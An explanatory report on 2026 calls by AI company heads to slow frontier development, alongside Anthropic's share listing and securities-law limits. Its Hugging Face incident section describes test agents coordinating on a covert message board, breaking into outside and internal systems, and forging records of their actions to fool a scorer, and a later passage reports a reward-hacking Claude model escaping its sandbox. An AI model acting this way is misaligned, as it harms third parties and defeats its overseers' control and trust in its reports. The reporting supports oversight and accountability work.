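# AI leaders' calls to slow AI development and Anthropic's 2026 share listing

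## What did Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's companies have at stake in the markets?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published an essay asking AI developers to improve their most capable systems more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX owns the maker of the Grok chatbot, backed him within hours, as Ingham reported in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* (2026). All three ran companies that had just raised enormous sums from investors or were about to. Whether these financial interests explain the calls for a slowdown or conflict with them depends first on what each company stood to gain or lose, and when.

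A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend, and a very capable system can still be badly aligned. Amodei's proposal, "pacing the frontier", means slowing the improvement of frontier models, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance that purpose against the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, with no set formula for doing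 so. This duty allows a board to slow down at some cost to shareholders but does not require it to. Outside shareholders have little say at Anthropic. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of the board, and a special share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

### How a company sells its first shares

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Before then, only occasional private funding rounds set the share price, and employees and early backers have few chances to sell. In the United States, an IPO follows a fairly fixed series of steps overseen by the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

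1. The company submits a draft registration document, the S-1, in confidence. Regulators review its finances before prospective investors can see them, as SiliconANGLE explained in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026). This step commits the company to nothing. When Anthropic (2026) announced its own draft on 1 June, it described the result as an "option to go public" and gave no price or number of shares.

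2. The company files the S-1 publicly. The main part is the prospectus, which sets out the accounts and the risks to buyers. Anthropic did this on 26 October, with blanks where the price range would go. The SEC does not vouch for the investment, and claiming that it does is a crime.

3. Executives and their banks go on a roadshow, presenting the company to large investors and gathering orders. The S-1 and all earlier drafts must have been public for at least 15 days by then, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

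4. An amended S-1 gives a price range, usually as the roadshow opens. Anthropic's amendment of 10 November, exactly 15 days after the public filing, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, as Bot Mutiny reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026).

5. The evening before trading, the company and its banks settle on a single price in light of the orders. It can fall outside the range, and Anthropic's came in above it, by the account in Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The banks usually hold an option to take extra shares at the same price. SpaceX first raised $75 billion in its June IPO, and that option lifted the total to $85.7 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

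6. The shares start trading, and from then on buyers and sellers set the price. SpaceX sold more than 555 million shares at $135, and they closed the first day at $160.95, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. That gap, about $14 billion across the shares on sale, went to the people who had bought at the offer price. SpaceX received none of it.

By the day Amodei published his essay, Anthropic had submitted a draft filing to the regulator, but the public could not yet read its accounts.

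### What executives may say before the sale

People in finance call the time around an IPO the quiet period, a term the law does not define. The law restricts selling shares but does not require silence. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not "offer" shares, in speech or in writing, before it has filed its registration statement, the S-1, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's guide for companies going public. A confidential draft does not count as that filing, so both Anthropic and OpenAI were still under the strictest limits in September. Once the S-1 is public, executives can pitch the shares in person and circulate the prospectus, but they cannot complete a sale until the registration takes effect.

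The SEC reads the word "offer" broadly enough to include remarks that merely stir up public interest in a company. According to Securities Lawyer 101 (2026), even optimistic comments about how fast a firm or its sector is growing can count as selling, because they shape investors' views before the vetted figures are available. Lawyers call this offence gun-jumping.

Against this the SEC has marked out several kinds of talk as safe:

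- A company may keep releasing ordinary factual information about its business. The SEC laid down the current version of this exemption in its offering reform, which appeared in the Federal Register (2005). For a company that is not yet public the protection stops at facts. Forecasts get it only if the company already reports to the SEC, a split visible in the list of rules that Mondaq published.

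- A company may put out a bare notice that it plans an offering. Anthropic and OpenAI both worded their June announcements under this rule.

- A company may sound out certain large investors, before or after filing, to learn whether they would be interested. The SEC extended this freedom to all companies in *Solicitations of Interest Prior to a Registered Public Offering* (2019).

False or misleading statements remain unlawful throughout.

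An essay about the dangers of AI does not fit neatly into any of these safe categories. It is not routine business information, and its forecasts had no automatic protection because Anthropic was not yet a reporting company. But a statement outside the categories breaks the law only if it amounts to an offer, and a warning of catastrophe is an unusual way to offer shares, unless it is read as advertising the product's power. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Communications during the IPO Process Best Practices and Pitfalls* (2025), describes the limits as a mixture of "rules, practice and judgment", and says companies can keep talking about their business in line with their past practice. Its firmest advice is never to mention the offering, since doing so forfeits most of the protections.

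As that advice suggests, Anthropic's executives had a legal reason in September not to discuss how a slowdown would affect their shares, even when critics raised the subject. Altman was less careful. On the day the essay appeared, *Fortune* published an interview in which he called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" and ruled out a 2026 listing. He said more than Gibson Dunn would recommend, though telling investors that no shares are coming does little to promote them. Musk faced no such limit, because the quiet period ends 25 days after an offering and SpaceX's had ended in early July.

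### Anthropic: a sale in preparation

Anthropic had the most at stake in the autumn. On 28 May it announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. Large cloud companies had committed $15 billion of the $65 billion earlier. This was the first disclosed round to value Anthropic above OpenAI. Four days later, Anthropic submitted its draft S-1.

The timetable for the listing came almost entirely from anonymous sources and changed repeatedly. In March, Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) gave October as the earliest date. In late August, the plan was to publish a prospectus after Labor Day (7 September) and list in late September or early October, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Reuters' *Anthropic delays IPO launch* (2026) reported on 4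 September, citing people familiar with the matter, that marketing would begin in mid-October at the earliest and that the listing would come days before the November midterm elections. Anthropic listed on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The September delay became public eight days before Amodei's essay, so the market's reaction to the essay cannot have caused the delay.

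Anthropic had picked the Nasdaq exchange and was considering raising as much as $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion, according to reports gathered in Randall's *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia was in talks to put in up to $10 billion as an anchor investor, whose early commitment reassures other investors. Randall's sources called all of these plans preliminary.

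Taken at face value, those figures mean Anthropic would sell about 5% of the company to raise $100 billion at a $2 trillion valuation. Founders, employees and earlier investors would keep the other 95%, so a 10% fall in the valuation would cost them about $190 billion on paper, nearly twice what the offering would raise. Insiders also normally agree to a lockup, which bans them from selling for about 180 days after the IPO, and The Standard reported that Anthropic was considering a longer one. It was also considering letting existing holders sell in the offering itself, but under the terms of 10 November they supplied less than 3% of the shares offered. Most insiders' gains therefore depended on the price months after the listing, which limits how much a burst of publicity in September could have been worth to them.

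What buyers would be paying for was growth. Companies like Anthropic tend to quote a "run rate", an estimate of annual revenue from a short recent period; the software developer Willison (2026) notes that the usual method is to multiply the latest month by twelve. Anthropic's figures rose steeply:

| Date | Annualised run rate |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion |
| Early April 2026 | above $30 billion |
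| May 2026 | above $47 billion |
| End of July 2026 | above $65 billion |

The $65 billion run rate came from a Bloomberg report, which Axios summarised in *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). If it was calculated in the usual way, by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve, it implies revenue of about $5.4 billion in July, compared with a monthly average of roughly $3.8 billion in the second quarter. Actual revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter, according to documents described by Fortune (2026), and more than $11.5 billion in the second, up from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025.

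*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) shows that Anthropic reported $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of 2026 in its public S-1, very close to the sum of the two leaked quarterly figures. The S-1 also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which about $72.4 billion came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) and similar instruments. As the company's valuation rose, so did the value of what it owed the holders of these instruments, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The loss from operations was $693 million.

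At a $2 trillion valuation, a buyer would have paid about 31 times the July run rate, compared with closer to 20 times in May. Investors pay that much only if they expect sales to grow, and Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, one of Anthropic's lead investors, credited the adoption of Claude to its "latest advancements" in the company's May announcement. Amodei was therefore asking to slow the advances that had been driving up the valuation, a few weeks before he hoped to sell shares based on it. Anthropic would also still owe payments under its compute commitments (contracts to pay for computing capacity over future years) if development slowed.

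### OpenAI: an option it did not use

On 8 June, a week after Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration document for a share listing. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), the company said it expected the news to leak and had not decided on timing. It added that "it may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

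OpenAI had raised $122 billion in its latest funding round at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Hits $965 Billion Valuation*. That was nearly twice what Anthropic raised in May. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI's revenue run rate was above $40 billion, but cautioned that the two companies may not calculate the figure in the same way. If they do, OpenAI had fallen well behind Anthropic, which it had long outsold.

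OpenAI gave up less than the headlines suggested when Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. Investors had expected one that year, but the company had never promised it. In June OpenAI had already given commercial reasons for waiting, though safety may have been the deciding reason in September.

### Musk: shares already on the market

In February, SpaceX acquired xAI, which develops Grok, as Bloomberg noted in *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026), though press reports in September often described xAI as Musk's AI company. Investors who wanted a stake in Grok had to buy shares in SpaceX, which included its rocket business.

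SpaceX had listed on Nasdaq on 12 June under the ticker SPCX, in the largest IPO in history at the time. Reuters put its value at the offer price at $1.77 trillion. Its value passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading, making Musk the first person worth a trillion dollars. When he endorsed Amodei's essay, he held a very large stake in a listed company whose share price rested partly on AI, though he had no offering to promote or protect.

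Anthropic is also a customer of Musk's SpaceX, which supplies it with computing from 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year at that rate. SpaceX disclosed the contract in its prospectus, and TNW described it in *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO*. SpaceX competes with Claude through Grok while earning money from the computing that Claude needs.

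## What led up to the calls to slow down?

Campaigners proposed deliberately slowing AI development in 2023, more than three years before Amodei published his essay in September 2026, but the AI companies ignored them. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted the idea in principle, provided that their rivals slowed down too.

The argument over the companies' motives depends partly on who controlled the timing. Anthropic and OpenAI chose when to publish their warnings and proposals in January and June, and two of these came within days of the companies' moves towards selling shares. They did not choose the incident in July when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic also did not choose when one of its researchers resigned publicly, four days before Amodei's essay. A July letter from more than 1,200 AI company employees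 is a mixed case, because Amodei and other executives signed it and both companies endorsed it.

### From campaigners to company policy

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking developers to pause training for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, who launched xAI later that year. The halt was to be voluntary, and the companies ignored the request, according to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*. Opponents of a pause argued that if careful developers stopped, less careful ones would take the lead. Three years later the heads of the leading companies said they could not slow down alone, for much the same reason.

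At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would be open to a pause if others joined. Amodei said he would "figure something out" if just he and Hassabis were involved, according to the protest group Stop The AI Race. Both men thought a slower pace would be safer, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*, but neither would act on his own.

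The week after Davos, Amodei (2026) warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be one to two years away. He feared that terrorists might kill millions with biological weapons, and he named AI companies themselves as a danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted these passages at length. He also wrote that AI was "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to place any restraint on it.

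Amodei's policy advice was much milder than his warnings. He criticised "doomerism", said regulation often backfires and asked for limited rules. He wrote that tougher action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", though he saw a decent chance that it would become necessary. By that standard, his call for a slowdown eight months later needed new evidence to support it.

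On 4 June, three days after submitting its draft S-1, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an article on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. Most of the article presents evidence that this had begun. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic conceded that this overstated the gain in productivity. On a standard test of speeding up the training code for a small AI model, Claude's average speedup had risen from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Claude remained weaker than people at deciding which problems were worth working on.

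Anthropic then turned to pausing. It said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily stop frontier development, and that it expected to do so itself if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It gave two reasons for not going first:

- One company's pause would change who was in the lead without creating any wider process for deciding what to do next.

- Verification would be hard, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever cheated could take the lead.

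Few people expected the condition to be met soon, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), so the statement committed Anthropic to very little in practice. Jack Clark, the co-founder who co-wrote the article, said he wanted to give people a sense of what was coming and wanted lawmakers to hear about the subject early, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that some observers wondered whether the company was stirring up interest before its share sale.

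On 8 June, the same day it announced its own confidential filing, OpenAI raised the idea of an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary.

Amodei raised his demands the same month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that the risks were now "clearly here" and that it was no longer enough to require companies to disclose their safety practices, the policy Anthropic had backed until then. His main evidence was his own company's model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks of use on important systems. This evidence met the test he had set in January.

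He took the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, as his model for regulating AI. Under Anthropic's proposal:

- Qualified outsiders would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

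- The government could block a model's release if the tests showed unacceptable risk in one of those areas, with protections against political favouritism.

- Developers would have to guard their models against theft and promptly report safety incidents.

These rules would control which models reach the public but would not directly limit how fast a company trains the next one, so in June Amodei was not yet calling for a slowdown. But he wrote that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that stricter measures could then be necessary. He also rejected the view that AI had a public relations problem, saying that people were worried because the risks were real.

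The US government was already intervening in the AI industry, with few published rules. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. By July, both companies therefore had a practical reason to want predictable rules, whatever they thought about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

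### The Hugging Face incident

On 11 July hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter 2026, *Photos*). A March protest by the same group, Stop the AI Race, had drawn only dozens (Campbell 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). The organisers wanted every chief executive to promise publicly to pause if all the other labs did. Anthropic had said in June that it expected to do roughly this, but it had not promised to.

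While they marched, agents that OpenAI was testing were breaking into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, without OpenAI's knowledge. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, running programs and reacting to the results. The fullest accounts, both published on 26 August, are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises a longer technical report, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

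OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. Each problem requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. The set included 198 problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were impossible. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. An unreleased research model caused most of the trouble, though the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Both ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products.

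Agents stuck on impossible problems found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They divided up the work, and a few coordinators handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR separately examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, then went ahead. OpenAI also found agents that refused and left.

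The dates below come from OpenAI's account and from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | Agent activity knocks out the shared service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
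| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents find login details for Hugging Face and break into its servers |
| 13–19 July | Agents push further into OpenAI's own research systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover that its agents were responsible |
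| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits its role |

The agents ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took complete control of at least one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They took over a customer's program running on Modal, a cloud computing provider, and gained full administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

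The attack did not improve the agents' scores, and OpenAI and METR explain it differently. OpenAI says a primary driver was cheating by looking up solutions online. METR concluded that the agents mostly already had what they needed, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the right answer to any problem. In its account, they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's explanation looks stronger, and OpenAI partly supports it by reporting that agents kept attacking days after finding correct answers.

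Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained small successful forgeries. In every case METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not the people in charge.

Other points remain open:

- Press reports differ on how many companies the agents hacked. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) counted Modal as a second victim, but METR said the agents had compromised only the customer's rented space, not Modal's own systems.

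- Several outside experts thought the unreleased model had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this by late July, according to Nolan.

- METR could not examine everything. OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions, which left out its safeguards and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. It could also remove non-public information. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and it admitted weighing the risk that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It stood by its findings.

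OpenAI had little control over the disclosure. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, contained it, reported it to law enforcement and gone public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. OpenAI did choose to let outsiders investigate, and much of what it published was embarrassing. Staff had seen warning signs in May, and the company had not switched on its system for monitoring agents' reasoning during these tests. In a later trial, OpenAI found that the system's current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also chose to call the incident a "warning shot", which a cynic could read as a boast about the models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, took a darker view than OpenAI, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last warning shot people get.

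### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Since no company or country could easily slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

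The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some coverage was unclear about this. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), for example, described them as urging the government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party's support.

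The list had 1,224 names within a day, and Willison (2026) later put it at 1,324. Amodei signed, as did several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced a count by company from the first evening in thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*:

| Company | Signers | Share of staff listed on LinkedIn |
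|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These rough shares suggest that about one in ten Anthropic employees signed. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX was absent, so Musk's endorsement in September was not backed by any visible movement among his own staff.

The letter's argument closely follows Anthropic's June article, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the letter. Support from senior executives as well as lower-ranking staff helped give the letter weight. Its wording was cautious for something meant to frighten or impress the public. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the letter played down the danger and that phrases such as "may need the option to buy time" were evasive. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and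 sensible, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures.

OpenAI endorsed the letter too. On the day it appeared, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could strengthen its defences. He linked this to the Hugging Face incident, which he said had forced OpenAI to pause some of its own training.

By late August OpenAI had made that pause a public policy. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR, in *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development*, that the company was temporarily slowing the development of its leading models. On 26 August OpenAI said it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Two days later it began training a new model, which it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. The hold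 covered one stage of training, so starting a new model did not necessarily break it, but doing so shows how limited the slowdown was.

Anthropic was under pressure over incidents of its own. In July it disclosed that its models were involved in several cybersecurity incidents, and on 10 August Representative Greg Casar wrote to Amodei asking for the records. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called Anthropic's reply "insufficient" and said it had not addressed, among other questions, how often the company's models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year.

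### The week of 8 September

Pachocki was the first senior figure to speak that month. On Sunday 6 September he wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, a remark quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. He also argued that developers would need more powerful AI to make later systems safe, which is a reason to continue development.

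On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". Coxon added that the fear inside the companies was real and "not a marketing stunt".

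Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Reports soon confused the period he meant. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by saying researchers had warned of destruction "this decade", but that matches Coxon's phrase, "by the end of the decade", or about 2030. Hubinger's words most naturally mean the ten years to 2036, and applying his figure to the shorter period makes it much more alarming. He also described the risk from existing models as "low", according to GDN Online, and he was worried about systems that might soon improve themselves.

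The number is one researcher's judgement, not a calculation, but it was not unusual in the field. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about such an outcome resulting from losing control of advanced AI.

A second Anthropic team leader, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

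Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been there for four months, two months short of receiving any shares, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, which gave him some interest in the industry's success, but attacking both companies seems unlikely to serve that interest. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but was concerned about what competition would push it to do later.

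Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic when they made their remarks, during the quiet period before its share sale. It seems very unlikely that the company's lawyers would have chosen that week for a senior employee to announce that it had no plan for its central safety problem. Amodei published his essay four days after the resignation and cited the Hugging Face incident in support. The resignation may have affected when he published, but the substance of the essay had been developing since at least June.

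## What did Dario Amodei ask for in September 2026?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei asked every company that builds frontier models to improve them more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His one firm promise for Anthropic was to give outside evaluators lasting access to the company, much like the access employees have. He did not promise that Anthropic would slow down alone, and the measures that would slow anyone down needed rival companies, governments or China to agree.

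Amodei's title echoed the employees' letter he had signed in July. The letter's signers wanted tools for slowing AI development later, whereas Amodei wanted the slowdown to start. Mowshowitz had already discussed when such a slowdown would be prudent in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Amodei's call reversed his earlier position. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, he had thought in January that slowing AI was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

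### Why he thought it was urgent

Amodei's first reason was the speed of AI progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which each model does more of the AI research than the last, so the next one arrives sooner. Developers then have less time to study each model before a more capable one replaces it. Amodei feared that recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI, and said companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

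Readers could check only part of this. Anthropic's main article on recursive self-improvement was from June, so its figures could show that the process had begun but not that it had sped up over the summer. Amodei was well placed to see such an acceleration inside Anthropic, but outsiders had to take his word for much of it.

His second reason was the Hugging Face incident. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he argued that a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, such a swarm could take over "the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled together, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Axios's report, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), gave only the lower end of that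 range, "as soon as six months from now".

This prediction assumes that capabilities rise while alignment and safeguards stay the same. That assumption is open to doubt because a company can fix faults like OpenAI's weakened safeguards and inactive monitoring. Amodei argued against blaming OpenAI alone, saying that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wanted every frontier company to act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it.

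An Anthropic study that he linked to supports him on this. According to *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026), researchers deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. All had known loopholes that let the model score well without doing the work. By the end, the model cheated in 40% of its attempts. In simulated tests, it also broke out of its restricted workspace, stole login details and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, much as OpenAI's agents had done. Anthropic said its own recent incidents came partly from imperfect filtering of faulty environments, and described its filtering as "reasonably diligent, but not well enough".

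A fairly ordinary fault in training can therefore produce this behaviour in more than one company's models. But the study has no bearing on the range of 6 to 12 months, which is Amodei's judgement and which he presented as "my worry".

### What pacing would leave alone

Amodei wanted each company to take enough time to align and safeguard its models, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that it had. He ruled out a halt, so companies would keep training models and making technical progress, and he expected that progress to "still seem fast".

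He also wrote that campaigners' 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense to him because he questioned what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Studying their alignment risks, he wrote, felt like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models, by contrast, were "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

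This is a fair point about laboratory research, because nobody can study how agents conspire until agents can conspire. It is weaker as an objection to the 2023 letter, which called for developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and for independent experts to audit them. Amodei's plan also relies on outside checks and common standards. People could have started on those in 2023, however limited the models were, and evaluators might then have been working inside OpenAI by the summer of 2026.

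Amodei now thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to advance alignment. They could use the time for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, which he compared to scanning a brain. According to Vonk, Amodei admitted that researchers still understood only a tiny fraction of what happens inside models, but thought a focused effort could improve this a great deal in one to two years. The loophole study suggests a more modest use of the time, finding and repairing faulty training environments before models learn from them. Amodei also wanted time for the public to debate how to use the technology.

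### The promise: evaluators inside the company

The first of Amodei's three steps is for every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, such as METR. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training that produces them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other companies.

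Under the terms Vonk listed, evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and a contract giving them the right to publish what they found. Anthropic could redact material sensitive for security or commercial reasons, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable.

Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei conceded the weakness of these reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights this line.

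Outside testers had a different problem, because they often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out why that is too late:

- A misaligned model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with its successor.

- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Testers who see only the model cannot tell whether the company's monitoring covers everything its models do.

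- A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently.

The Hugging Face incident fits this account well. An unreleased model caused most of the trouble, and OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs in May that an evaluator required to report incidents might have pursued. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had an interest in the answer because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its reasoning about this case is sound.

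Amodei cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent. Government examiners have long worked on site at the largest American banks, reading internal records and questioning managers to catch problems early. Embedded evaluators would have a similar view of an AI company's daily work but would not have similar powers.

This is Karpf's main objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He wrote that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that banks take them seriously because of the threat of very large fines. Anthropic's evaluators would instead rely on a contract.

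Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. He kept seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argued that if evaluators earned a similar amount, the money would come from people heavily invested in Anthropic, and if they earned a fifth of that, they would eventually apply to work there. He thought a closer precedent was Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He quoted another critic, SE Gyges, who thinks METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

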